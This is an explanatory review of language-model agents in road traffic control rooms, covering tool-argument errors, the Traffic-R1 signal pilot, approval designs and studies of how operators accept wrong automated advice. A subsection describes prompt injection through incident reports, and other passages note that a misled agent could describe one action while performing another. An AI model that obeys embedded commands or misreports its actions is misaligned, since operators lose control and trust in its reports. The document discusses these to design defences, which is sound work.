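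An agent may more often pass a tool the wrong arguments (values such as a sign number) than choose the wrong tool. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied an agent built on GPT-3.5 that carried out simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill. The agent had a fully correct plan in 717 cases, but 235 of them still ended in a wrong result. Only 2.6% of these failures came from choosing the wrong tool. The rest divided almost evenly between wrong arguments and steps where the agent failed to produce a valid action. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so the failure rate is weak evidence about current agents, but the breakdown suggests that a score for tool choice can miss most failures.

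On Route 9, the agent might post the warning on sign 141 instead of sign 114. Both signs exist, so the command is valid, but sign 141 faces southbound traffic. Software can compare the command with the incident record and reject any sign that isn't upstream of the crash on the northbound side. This check fails if the record lists the wrong direction.

An agent can also act on outdated information. Suppose it reads at 17:50 that all six signals on Mill Road are running their normal plan, then waits for an operator to approve a diversion. At 17:53 a second operator changes one of the signals to let fire engines out. At 17:55 the first operator approves the diversion, and the agent overwrites the change. The software can prevent this by giving each signal's settings a version number and rejecting any command based on an older version. The agent then has to read the signals again and ask for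 a new approval. A time limit on approvals also helps when something changes that isn't recorded in a database.

An agent that stops partway through a task can leave traffic worse off than if it had never started. If it puts up signs telling freeway drivers to use Mill Road and then loses its connection before changing the signals, Mill Road gets extra traffic but no extra green time. The agent should therefore change the signals before the signs when it sets up the diversion, and clear the signs before resetting the signals when it ends it. A failure between the two steps then leaves Mill Road with more green time than it needs, which delays the side streets but avoids the larger queue on Mill Road.

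A lost connection can also make the agent repeat a command that has already worked, because it sends the command again if it gets no reply within the time limit. Repeating "set Mill Road's green to 66 seconds" does no harm, but repeating "add 8 seconds" takes 16 seconds from Fifth Street and leaves pedestrians too little time to cross. Tools that change signals should therefore always set a specific value instead of adding to the current one.

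Each kind of action needs its own fallback for when the agent fails. Signals can keep running the last approved plan, but someone has to write a crash warning by hand. Li and colleagues point out that an agency must decide in advance who keeps the approved plan running, who withholds an advisory and who calls in an operator when the model is unavailable.

#### Instructions inside an incident report

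A language model receives both the operator's request and the incident report as text, so it may follow a sentence in the report that is phrased as a command. Someone could insert such a sentence deliberately, for instance through a public web form, or a report could include one by accident when it quotes an instruction meant for a tow crew.

Li and colleagues recommend testing whether such text can trigger unauthorised tool calls or expose protected data, and whether narrow permissions and argument checks prevent this. One practical arrangement is to split the work so that the model that reads public reports has no tools that change anything and can pass on only fixed fields, such as direction and lane. This prevents it from passing on a hidden command, but it could still pass on a false lane number.

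Confirmation is a weaker defence if the model that issues the command also writes the summary that the operator approves, because a misled model could describe one action and carry out another. The control-room software should generate the confirmation text directly from the command, so that the operator sees "Sign 141, southbound" if the agent is about to use sign 141.

Logs make it possible to undo and investigate these failures, but don't prevent them. Li and colleagues want each log to link the inputs, tool calls, check results and approved actions. The model's explanation is a poor substitute for a log because it may not match what the tools did.

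### The Traffic-R1 pilot

*Traffic-R1* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest public account of staff supervising a language model on live traffic signals. The model, also called Traffic-R1, is small, with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The team trained it first on 3,000 traffic situations for which human experts had approved or corrected the signal choice, then in a simulated network of 16 intersections. Three of the seven authors list the Chinese company PCITECH as an affiliation.

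The pilot covered ten four-way intersections, 600 to 800 metres apart, in the commercial centre of an unnamed Chinese city. More than 55,000 vehicles pass through the area every day. Cameras and radar supplied the traffic data.

For routine traffic, a conventional program used the past 30 days of data to forecast the next day's flows. Traffic-R1 turned the forecast into a signal plan, and experts at the traffic authority had to approve the plan before it ran. During incidents, the model could make immediate changes under expert supervision. The paper doesn't specify whether an expert had to approve each change first or could only step in afterwards.

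During the six-week trial, the team alternated weekly between Traffic-R1 and manual control by human operators, and compared weekday evenings from 16:00 to 19:30.

| Measure | Manual control | Traffic-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average queue | 34.5 | 31.3 |
| Maximum queue | 50.3 | 48.1 |
| Staff hours per day | Over 2 | Over 0.5 |

The average queue was 9.3% shorter with Traffic-R1, but it's hard to tell how much of that was due to the model. Li and colleagues note that the team didn't match the weeks for traffic demand or estimate the uncertainty. With only three weeks on each side of the comparison, rain or a holiday sale could have affected one side more than the other. The paper also gives no unit for queue length, so a figure of 31.3 could mean vehicles or metres.

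Small differences in demand can have a large effect on queues. In the Fifth Street example, 5% fewer arrivals would have cut the queue's growth by 26%, from 76 cars an hour to 56.

The pilot compared Traffic-R1 with manual control but not with a conventional adaptive controller, so it also doesn't show whether the job needs a language model. In the team's simulations, the average trip took only 1% to 8% longer under max-pressure, the conventional controller described earlier, than under Traffic-R1, though the gap in waiting time was larger.

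Zou and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't analyse instability caused by hallucination in the field, because the pilot was small and the traffic authorities imposed restrictions. So there is no evidence on how often the model misread a situation on the road, or whether the experts noticed.

#### Matching the traffic managers

The team separately tested the model on 200 written examples based on real incident records, such as a school bus loading in the eastbound lane. The model chose which of four sets of traffic movements should get the next green light. Its choice matched the traffic managers' recorded action in 85% of the examples, compared with 25% for random guessing and 93% for DeepSeek-R1, a model more than 200 times larger.

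The model and the managers disagreed on the other 30 examples. Some of the model's choices may have been harmless, since several of the published examples accept two answers. Others could have sent traffic towards an injured pedestrian. Both count equally as errors in a single match rate. An agency would want to see the 30 cases and know how many a supervising expert would have stopped in time.

#### What less staff time may mean

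In the table, staff time fell by about 75%, from "over 2" to "over 0.5". In the abstract, which they kept for the 2026 conference version, Zou and colleagues claim only that the system halves operator workload. Both could be true, because the table's figures are imprecise.

Half an hour a day for ten intersections is three minutes each, and that may have to cover incidents as well as the routine plan. The time saved does not show how carefully experts check the plans. Because they no longer write the plans, they would need less time even if they read every one carefully, and someone who knows an intersection well may spot an odd green time quickly. They would save as much time, or more, if they approved each plan after only a glance.

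The paper doesn't report how many plans the experts changed or rejected, which would be the useful figure. Even that number could be ambiguous. If the experts changed nothing in three weeks, either the plans were very good or the review was very weak, and the only way to tell would be to give them a deliberately faulty plan.

### Approve each step, approve the plan, or watch

Approving each step gives the operator the most control and lets them correct a detail without starting again. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents offer both a simple confirmation and a mode that hands control back to the person so they can change the values.

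The benefit of review depends on how carefully operators check. At SwRI's rate, three steps all succeed 74% of the time without review. This rises to 92% if an operator catches and corrects 70% of the wrong choices, but only to 81% if the operator catches 30%. The Mill Road diversion might need 11 approvals: one camera, one log entry, three signs and six signals. At ten seconds each, they would take nearly two minutes, and the last few may get little attention. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that approval requests can make reviews worse when they come too often or under time pressure.

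Approving a whole plan replaces the 11 requests with one. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a research system, ACE, that works this way. It also describes a coding agent, Devin, that asks for approval of the plan and later of the finished code. The operator can see how the steps fit together, for example that the signals change before the signs, but a plan can look sensible and still be wrong.

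He and colleagues tested these approaches with 248 people recruited online. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or correct each step, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. The participants worked on six tasks, three of which came with a flawed plan.

| What participants could do | Tasks with a correct result |
|---|---|
| Neither | 54% |
| Check each step | 53% |
| Edit the plan | 47% |
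| Both | 56% |

These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Of the people who couldn't edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan to give a correct outcome. Editing made a few currency exchanges succeed that would otherwise have failed, but it made the three good plans slightly worse. Checking the steps helped most with a trip to Japan, for which the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Correct results rose from 6% to 23%, so most people still let a wrong itinerary through. He and colleagues conclude that involving people in the steps helps more consistently than involving them in the plan, though both add to their workload.

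The experiment is a poor guide to how often control room operators would catch an agent's errors, because the participants weren't operators, they had no traffic to watch, and the agent was weak by today's standards. The cases where the agent failed despite a correct plan are more informative, because they show that approving a plan in words isn't enough. For example, an agent can turn "Warn northbound drivers" into a command to the wrong sign. The plan should list the exact signs, signals and settings, and the software should allow only those commands.

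Plan approval works best when staff have time to consider the plan. Zhou (2026), in *上海公安通过科技赋能精细分配通行资源*, reports that Shanghai police use a congestion agent at more than 1,800 intersections. In one shopping district, the agent traced a recurring jam to a narrow bicycle lane and poorly coordinated signals. The traffic department then set the signals to start clearing the downstream queue 12 seconds before the upstream traffic gets a green light. Its staff had far more time to consider this change than an operator has during an incident. Zhou doesn't say whether the agent uses a language model.

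The remaining option is to let the agent act while a person watches and can stop it. This avoids approval delays, but it works only if the person can react in time to prevent harm. An agent that takes two seconds per action completes the 11 steps on Mill Road in 22 seconds. If the operator needs 15 seconds to notice a mistake and press stop, they can prevent at most the last four steps. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) observes that tools for overseeing agents are generally designed for users with time for deliberate inspection, while many waits are short and unpredictable. Operators will probably use such waits for other work, such as answering the phone.

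Beijing's signal agents seem closer to this arrangement. *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口* (*Beijing Daily*, 2026) describes five cooperating agents that diagnose congestion, write timing plans and send them to the signals at 62 intersections. The article doesn't mention anyone approving individual plans or say whether the system uses a language model. The system completes a round of checks every 15 to 20 minutes, which is slow enough for a person to follow. Average delay at the main intersections reportedly fell by at least 15%.

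Operators who stop an agent also need another way to control the signals. A commentary in the *Beijing News* (2026), *“AI交警”上岗，提升通行效率也是治堵良策*, points out that the Beijing system depends on sensors and network links, and calls for a manual takeover plan and a quick return to conventional control. Staff who seldom adjust the signals by hand would need to practise taking over.

An agency can combine the three approaches. On Route 9, the agent could move cameras without approval while the operator watches, and one approval could cover the signs and the stored signal plans. A new timing plan would still go to a signal engineer, in line with the earlier ranking of actions by harm. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes triggers that halt an agent and call a person, such as an irreversible action or low confidence. Confidence is the least dependable of these, because a model can report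 high confidence when it is wrong. A rejected command or a change in the incident record is a better trigger, since ordinary software can detect it without the model.

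## How often traffic controllers accept wrong advice from automation

An approval step protects road users only when the reviewer rejects bad proposals. There is no public data on how often the experts in the Traffic-R1 pilot did so. There is more evidence on older automation, which recommends a setting, a route or a change of course without using a language model. Most of this evidence comes from simulations, often with students. In the experiments closest to road traffic control, students accepted anywhere from under one in six to about seven in eight of the wrong suggestions, depending partly on what was wrong with the suggestion.

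### The right answer for the wrong ramp

*Coping with Unreliable Automation* (Morar, 2018), a doctoral thesis at the University of Birmingham, describes three experiments on ramp metering, which uses traffic lights at freeway entrances to let cars on a few at a time. Morar modelled the task on the control room in Grenoble, France, where operators couldn't adjust the ramp lights themselves. A European research project was developing an automated system to control the lights, and the operators' job would include spotting its mistakes.

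In the first experiment, the screen had four panels: a map, a graph of recent traffic on one ramp, a diagram of all 17 ramps, and the computer's suggestion to raise, lower or keep the rate at which cars enter. For example, the rate should go up if many cars were waiting and few were getting through. Participants had to press "accept" if the suggestion fitted the graph and all four panels referred to the same ramp, and "challenge" otherwise. Each person did 32 trials, and "accept" was the correct response in only eight.

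Three traffic experts from Grenoble scored 97%, 100% and 97%. Morar also tested 17 students and excluded one who had misunderstood the task. Three of the remaining 16 did as well as the experts. The other 13 usually rejected suggestions that didn't fit the graph. But when the suggestion fitted the graph and the panels showed different ramps, they rejected it only about one time in eight. Overall, the 16 students accepted roughly 70% of these suggestions.

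This resembles the mistake on Mill Road, where a valid timing plan went to the wrong intersection. The instructions had told the students to check for this kind of error, and the information they needed was on the screen. Morar tracked the eye movements of seven students, five of them from the weaker group. Those five spent much more of their time looking at the graph than at the panels used only to identify the ramp, yet in a typical trial they glanced at nearly all of the four panels. A log showing that an operator opened the camera view is therefore weak evidence that the operator compared it with the draft.

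Morar suggests a parallel with radiology, where doctors sometimes stop searching an image after they find the first abnormality. The students may have stopped checking once they had answered the harder question, whether the suggestion fitted the graph.

The experts' scores are encouraging, but there were only three experts, and they had good reason to be suspicious because three-quarters of the suggestions needed a challenge. An operator whose assistant gets the location wrong in one draft out of 50 has much less reason to look for the error. Operators using language models seem likely to repeat the weaker students' mistake, because a draft can describe a crash sensibly and still put it at the wrong exit. The wrong location may even be harder to spot in a draft, where it appears in the middle of a sentence instead of at the top of a panel.

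### A good adviser and a poor one

Morar's second experiment tested whether people adjust to the quality of the advice. It had 23 students, and the analysis included the 19 who attempted every condition. Each student had 128 trials, and the computer was right 81% of the time in half of them and 25% of the time in the other half. The students chose their own answer, then decided whether to submit it or the computer's. Nobody told them how reliable the computer was or whether their answers were right.

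In *Joint human-automation decision making in road traffic management*, Morar and Baber (2017) report that participants averaged 94% correct with a good automated adviser and 90% with a poor one. Accuracy ranged from 87% to 96% across all conditions. Morar and Baber conclude that participants ignored the poor adviser and tended to accept the good one's suggestions, even when they were wrong.

The second part of that conclusion is less certain than it sounds. In the thesis, the students' answers typically matched the good adviser's in 81% of trials, but a student who never looked at the suggestions and got every answer right would have matched them just as often.

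The students accepted at most about a third of the good adviser's wrong suggestions. They got about 6% of the trials wrong and the computer was wrong in about 19%, so if every mistake came from copying the computer, they accepted 6 ÷ 19 of its wrong suggestions. With the poor adviser, the same calculation gives a maximum of 10 ÷ 75, or about 13%. The true figures could be much lower, because people also make mistakes of their own. The students may have over-relied more on the better adviser, but these results don't establish that they did.

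They do rule out one bad strategy. Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017), in *Traffic Flow Management Tools*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), cite a 2002 experiment by Wiegmann in which some people agreed with a tool about as often as it was supposed to be right. If a tool is right 80% of the time and someone agrees with a random 80% of its suggestions, the chance of a right answer is

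0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

This figure assumes only two possible answers and would be lower if there were more. Accepting all the advice would give a score of 80%. Morar's students scored 94%, so most of them must have been checking the data.

Individual results differed widely from the averages. Scores varied about twice as much with the poor adviser as with the good one, and Morar suspects that some students never realised how bad the poor adviser was. A control room's average catch rate could likewise combine one operator who catches almost every error with another who catches very few.

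The students in this experiment were also better than the first group at noticing when the windows showed different ramps. The ramps differed in half of the poor adviser's trials, and the students couldn't have scored 90% without noticing most of these mismatches. They may have done better because they had to choose their own answer, whereas the first group only had to accept or challenge one. But the two experiments also had different participants and screens, so the reason isn't clear.

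The computer's suggestion appeared before the student answered in half the trials and afterwards in the other half. The thesis reports that the order made no significant difference to accuracy or to how often the student's answer matched the computer's, but the abstract of the 2017 paper reports that the order did affect performance. Until someone repeats the experiment, there is little basis for expecting operators to catch more errors just because they answer first.

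Some trials also required a reason for the answer. The typical decision took 9.5 seconds with a reason and 6 without, but accuracy didn't improve, and with the good adviser it fell slightly. Some students told Morar that filling in the reason felt like a separate job.

#### Two screens

The third experiment had 24 participants with no experience in traffic management. The computer was right 20%, 50% or 80% of the time. The last two columns in the table are calculated from Morar's averages.

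| Computer right | Participants right | Answers matching the computer's | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84% | 24% | 5–13% | 0–30% |
| 50% | 86% | 49% | 0–13% | 3–15% |
| 80% | 92% | 78% | 0–16% | 2–6% |

The bottom row shows how the calculation works. The computer was right in 80% of trials, but participants agreed with it in only 78%, so they must have rejected right advice in slightly more trials than they accepted wrong advice. Participants made one of these two mistakes in at most 8% of trials, the share they got wrong, so they accepted wrong advice in at most about 3%. The computer gave wrong advice in 20% of trials, which means participants accepted at most about 16% of its wrong advice, allowing for rounding. Morar removed the slowest trials before the analysis, which could shift these ranges a little.

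On these figures, the participants caught at least 84% of the wrong suggestions, which is a good rate, but their task was easy. They dealt with one event at a time, chose from three answers and could consult a table of the rules. A language model's draft can be wrong in far more ways, and no table lists them. None of the three experiments included people working without the computer, so it isn't known whether the advice helped.

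Morar also compared two screen designs. The first kept the ramp data in a separate window, and participants had to request the camera picture. The second showed the data on the map beside the ramp and switched to the right camera automatically. Participants preferred the second design and took 10 seconds per decision with it, compared with 14 with the first. Their typical score was 90% with the second design and 95% with the first, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

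But on the faster screen, scores were 95% when the computer was most reliable and 85% when it was least reliable. There was no significant difference on the slower screen. Morar suggests that having everything in one place may have made people more willing to accept the computer's advice. The evidence is thin, since each person did only ten trials for each combination of screen and reliability. Still, agencies buying a well-designed assistant have reason to measure errors as well as speed.

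### Signallers who know their system

Railway signallers can work with an automated system for years, far longer than the hour or so that Morar's volunteers spent with the program at most. On parts of the British network, a system called Automatic Route Setting (ARS) sets the tracks and signals for trains according to the timetable and decides which late train goes first. The signaller monitors it and can set a different route before it acts, or switch it off for a section of track. ARS doesn't indicate which route it is about to set, so signallers have to predict this from experience.

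Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed 21 signallers at eight workstations in four centres. All had used ARS for at least five years. Three were observed twice, for a total of 24 sessions. Each session lasted 90 minutes in the late afternoon, and an observer recorded the signaller's activity every five seconds. Afterwards, the signallers filled in a questionnaire about trust.

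On average, signallers spent 48% of the time monitoring the system, 9% intervening and 22% on other activities, such as chatting or making tea, but individuals varied widely. One signaller intervened for 1% of the session and another for 19%. Time spent on things other than signalling ranged from 4% to 66%, though nobody left the desk for more than three minutes. Differences in traffic can't have caused most of this variation, because signallers at the same workstation had nearly identical timetables.

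The signallers had only moderate trust in Automatic Route Setting (ARS). They agreed that it works well on normal days and strongly disagreed that it works well during disruption. Most thought it was less competent than they were, but only one chose not to use it. They seem to rely on ARS selectively and sensibly, although this means it helps them least when they are busiest.

The signallers who intervened least were more likely than those who intervened most to say that they understood how ARS works and why it makes its decisions. They also found it more predictable and trusted it more, but the two groups' ratings of its competence didn't differ significantly. Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding may matter more than reliability in real safety-critical systems. However, all the signallers used the same system, so its reliability couldn't explain much of the difference between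 them. Comparing a reliable system with an unreliable one might well give a different result.

There are also statistical reasons for some caution. The questionnaire had 19 statements, and Balfe and colleagues compared the answers for three kinds of activity, which makes 57 comparisons. About three would look significant by chance. Nine looked significant, all in the expected direction, but each group had only five to eight people. One signaller was observed on two trouble-free days at the same workstation and intervened far more on one than on the other, and Balfe and colleagues couldn't explain why.

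Signallers who spent more time on other things were more likely to say that, when ARS made a decision they were uncertain about, they were confident it was correct. Those are the decisions where a check would be most useful. The study didn't record whether ARS made wrong decisions or whether anyone accepted one, so it can't show how often signallers catch them.

The strength of this evidence is that it comes from professionals managing real trains at work. But ARS follows fixed rules, so a signaller can learn over the years which late train it will favour. A language model may respond differently to two similar incident reports, and a vendor can suddenly replace the model. Road operators may therefore find it harder to learn how a model behaves, and what they have learned can become outdated without their noticing.

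### Second-best routes under pressure

Knowing when a tool is weak seems to help most when people are busy. Woroch and colleagues tested this with 16 volunteers from an FAA technical centre, none with experience managing air traffic flow. The volunteers had four minutes to send five flights around a storm. Each flight had six open routes, scored on weather, congestion and delay, and the volunteers had to find the best one. Looking up a route took three seconds, so checking all 30 took at least 90 seconds.

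A recommendation tool suggested one or three routes for each flight. The reliable version included the best route for four of the five flights. The unreliable version never included it, and its best suggestion was the second- or third-best route. Meanwhile, the volunteers had to report overcrowded airspace and sort incoming messages. Each of these side tasks came up four times in the quieter rounds and ten times in the busier ones.

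Volunteers scored worst in busy rounds with the unreliable tool. Its poor suggestions lowered scores less in quiet rounds, because the volunteers had time to look up alternatives. This experiment is probably the most similar of these to a road operator's evening peak, when turning a camera to check a draft means leaving another task undone.

Half of the volunteers had also learned a simple rule for predicting when the tool would be reliable, based on the direction of the flights and which of two algorithms the tool was using. These volunteers did no better than the others in quiet rounds but clearly outperformed them in busy ones. On a ten-point scale, the volunteers as a whole rated their reliance on the tool at 6.5 when it was reliable and 4.1 when it wasn't, and the difference was larger among those who knew the rule.

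Such a rule would be less precise for a language model. An agency might know from its own tests that an assistant often gets lanes wrong but rarely gets the time wrong, and it could tell its operators this. But it couldn't promise that every draft with the correct time has no other errors.

Woroch and colleagues also state that people relied more on the tool in busy rounds, but the published averages are nearly the same, at 5.14 in quiet rounds and 5.16 in busy ones. The lower scores are better evidence that workload matters, though they don't show what share of the poor suggestions people accepted. Choosing the second-best route is a much milder mistake than sending drivers into a blocked lane. The volunteers also saw after every round how good the tool's suggestions had been, whereas a road operator may never find out that a message was wrong.

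### Experienced controllers with a faulty aid

The problem also affects experienced professionals. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested fully qualified air traffic controllers in a simulator with an automated aid for detecting conflicts, meaning aircraft on course to come too close to each other. The controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload when the aid was reliable, but when it was inaccurate, they were worse at detecting one conflict than when they worked without it.

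The comparison with manual work shows that the controllers could find the conflict by themselves and that having the aid made them less likely to do so. Morar's experiments and the rail study can't show this, because neither compared the same task with and without automation. But the result concerns a single type of conflict in a simulation, so it doesn't give a rate that would apply to other errors.

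A road operator could have the same difficulty with an assistant that reads call notes and camera feeds and lists the incidents needing attention. If the list is usually complete, the operator has less reason to scan the video wall for a stalled truck that isn't on it. This problem doesn't depend on how the list is worded, which is one reason to expect the result to carry over.

Imperfect advice can still be better than none. Woroch and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Trapsilawati and colleagues of a tool that advised controllers on how to resolve conflicts. Controllers performed better with the tool than without it, even when they used an "unreliable" version that offered a workable solution 80% of the time. Controllers who receive such advice already know the conflict exists and can look at it. Warning systems are different, because the absence of an alert can mean either that nothing is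 wrong or that the system has missed something.

A 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon, cited by Morar and by Balfe and colleagues, found that automation stops being useful below about 70% reliability. Below that level, people often did worse than with no automation, especially when they were busy. The figure is a rough guide and depends on what one counts. An assistant might get 95% of its fields right overall and still fall below 70% on lane status, as the two Google models did in the highway-camera test described earlier. An operator who trusts the whole draft because most of it is right would then be relying on the assistant for lane status, where it is often wrong.

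Automation can also reduce controllers' awareness of the situation. In an FAA (2002) study, 16 certified controllers handled simulated traffic with paper flight strips, electronic strips that showed conflicts, or software that detected conflicts and let them try out solutions. As automation increased, their awareness fell and their workload rose. Metzger and Parasuraman found that a reliable aid lowered workload, but the tools were different, and the FAA's was a prototype that controllers had to operate on top of their normal work.

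For a road operator, the loss of awareness may be the more important result. Typing a log entry forces the operator to think about the direction and the lane. An operator who only reads the assistant's entry may know less about the crash when checking the next draft.

### Rejecting advice that works

Operators can also rely on an assistant too little. An operator who rejects a correct draft has to write another by hand, and if this happens often, the assistant only adds to the workload. In *Strategic Conformance*, Westin (2017) studied whether air traffic controllers are more willing to accept advice that matches their own way of working.

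Sixteen people from the Shannon control centre in Ireland took part. Most were working controllers, and three were trainees near the end of their training. First they resolved simulated conflicts by hand, for example by turning one aircraft so that it passed behind another. About two weeks later, they got advice on the same conflicts from what they believed was an automated system. Half of the suggestions were recordings of each controller's own earlier solutions, and half were different solutions by colleagues. Westin had rotated the maps and renamed the waypoints, and the controllers later said they hadn't recognised their own solutions.

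All 512 suggestions would have resolved the conflict, but the controllers accepted only 337 (66%). They accepted 75% of the suggestions that were their own earlier solutions and 57% of those that were their colleagues'. They also responded about a second faster to their own.

The 34% rejection rate doesn't measure under-reliance alone. Westin had told the controllers that the advice would always work but might not be the best option, and had encouraged them to find solutions they preferred, so they lost little by rejecting a suggestion. The rate also doesn't show how often controllers accept wrong advice, because none of the advice was wrong.

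Traffic affected acceptance about as much as style did. The controllers accepted 75% of suggestions in heavy traffic and 57% in light traffic. Westin thinks they may not have fully evaluated the advice under time pressure. If so, controllers would also accept more wrong advice when a control room is busy, which fits the low scores in Woroch's busy rounds.

The experiment also compared two forms of approval. In one, a suggestion took effect only if the controller accepted it within 15 seconds. In the other, it took effect unless the controller rejected it in that time. Westin found no difference, but the controllers seldom let the 15 seconds run out, which is the only case where the two forms lead to different outcomes. A road operator with a caller on the line could easily miss such a deadline. The result therefore doesn't show that letting suggestions take effect by default is as safe as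 requiring the operator to accept them.

#### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

The controllers turned down a quarter of their own earlier solutions. Westin tested whether prejudice against automation might explain this in a follow-up with five experienced controllers, presenting some suggestions as a colleague's and others as a computer's. In questionnaires, the controllers slightly preferred the human adviser. In the simulation, the supposed source made little difference, and they sometimes accepted advice they disagreed with. Five people are too few to rule out a moderate effect, but there was no sign of a strong one.

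In a simulation at NASA's Ames Research Center, Hunt (2013) also found that operators' trust in a tool was distinct from how they used it (*The Impact of Trajectory Prediction Uncertainty on Reliance Strategy and Trust Attitude*). The tool recommended speeds so that aircraft would arrive on schedule, but errors in the wind forecast and in the assumed aircraft performance made its predictions less accurate.

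The operators could also issue a different speed from the one the tool advised. Hunt compared the two speeds, treating reliance as a matter of degree. Road operators can likewise change one phrase of a draft and keep the rest. If an agency counts only accepted and rejected drafts, it will miss both the errors that operators corrected and those they left in while editing something else.

Another of Westin's follow-ups better explained the rejections. It compared the solutions that controllers chose when they met the same conflict four times. They were consistent about the general approach, such as whether an aircraft should pass in front of another or behind it, but varied in details such as the direction and angle of the turn. Some of their "own" advice was therefore no longer what they would have chosen on the day. Controllers also disagreed with one another about the best solution.

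Rejections are hard to interpret. If an operator rejects 20% of an assistant's drafts, some of the rejected drafts may contain errors, and others may not be worded the way the operator likes.

A third follow-up tested nine trainee controllers with two displays, one of which showed more clearly how the conflicting aircraft affected each other. The trainees understood that display better. They accepted advice in their own style slightly more often than other advice, and the choice of display did not affect this preference. With the clearer display, however, they used speed changes more often to resolve conflicts, so some of the advice that Westin had recorded with the simpler display may no longer have matched their style.

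Matching an operator's style is much easier with a language model than it was with Westin's recordings. An agency could give the model an operator's past log entries and ask it to write in the same style. The operator would probably resist these drafts less, and would save time on rewording. But Westin warns that personalised automation can increase acceptance and trust regardless of how well it performs. A wrong direction written in the operator's own phrasing might be particularly easy to approve.

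## How often people accept wrong advice from language models

Older control-room software gives an operator a setting, a route or a warning. A language model also gives reasons, which are just as fluent when the advice is wrong. In the experiments below, people accepted between about a third and nearly nine-tenths of a model's wrong answers or proposals. None of the participants worked in a control room. Physicians are the best-studied professionals, and most of the other evidence comes from paid online participants and people who write software.

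### What a language model adds

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists complex text, conversational style and the variety of tasks people use them for among the features of language models that make over-reliance harder to measure. A paragraph about a crash, for example, can contain five correct facts and one false one, whereas a suggestion to let more cars through a ramp is right or wrong as a whole. The errors are also irregular, so the operator has no simple rule for when to check.

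A model's answer can also change with the wording of the question. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which models changed their answer when the user challenged it, rephrased the question or asked it again. For example, a model might answer "yes" to "Is the left lane of Route 9 blocked?" but "the right lane" to "Which lane of Route 9 is blocked?" An operator who asks both questions will notice the contradiction, but a busy operator will probably ask only one.

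*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent prose makes people less careful, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly. In the clearest experiment in the review, which involved no prose, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale, next to a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to give the product some credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

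So a rating with no explanation can mislead an expert if it seems to come from a capable machine. Written reasons may make this worse.

### Do reasons and source links help?

Kim and colleagues tested how people respond to the same answers with and without reasons. They asked 308 adults in the United States eight difficult factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional model called Theta, and half of the answers were wrong. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

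| What Theta showed | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Answer and source links | 73% | 68% |
| All three | 80% | 77% |

People agreed with bare answers more often when the answers were wrong because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people got wrong in an earlier test, so the wrong answer usually sounded more plausible. Many participants would have given that answer without Theta, and those who saw no links had little to check it against. The 78% figure therefore overstates how much people relied on the model.

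The differences between the rows are more informative. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers, so they did little to help people tell the two apart. Links to sources cut agreement with wrong answers by ten percentage points, but most of that gain disappeared when the answer also included an explanation. Participants opened a link only about a quarter of the time. Explanations also seemed to satisfy their curiosity. After a bare wrong answer, 65% said they would ask a follow-up question, compared with 28% after a wrong answer with an explanation.

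Three of the 12 wrong explanations revealed the error by contradicting themselves. One claimed that most South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People relied less on these answers. Similarly, if a control-room draft names one lane but quotes the caller naming another, an operator who reads both can notice the contradiction.

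Clinical studies have found similar results with other kinds of explanation. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians, but biased suggestions removed much of the improvement, and adding the model's reasoning did not restore it.

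A clearer account of an agent's work may not help people judge it much more accurately. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking what an agent had done. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident with a new display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, but their final decisions were not meaningfully more accurate.

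### Length and confident wording

People also judge an answer by how long it is and how sure it sounds. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had 301 people estimate the chance that a model's answer was correct, for 40 questions each. In one set of experiments, the models explained their answers in their usual way. In another, the researchers had the models begin their explanations with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and varied the length of the explanations from a single sentence to a long paragraph.

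Steyvers and colleagues found that confident wording and longer explanations both made people believe an answer more, but the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They measured this by how often participants rated a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 0.50 by guessing. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the sentence about confidence.

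The models' explanations left out useful information about how likely an answer was to be right. A model assigns a probability to each possible answer, which users normally don't see. On the same measure, these probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, compared with about 0.60 for people who read the usual explanations. In cases where the wording matched the internal probability, people's ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones considerably better.

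However, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because most lacked the expertise to find the right answer even when they knew the model's was doubtful. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time, although it was right only about half the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, and the model's answer would have been right in 39%. A traffic operator is better off because an operator who doubts what the model says about a lane can turn a camera to check.

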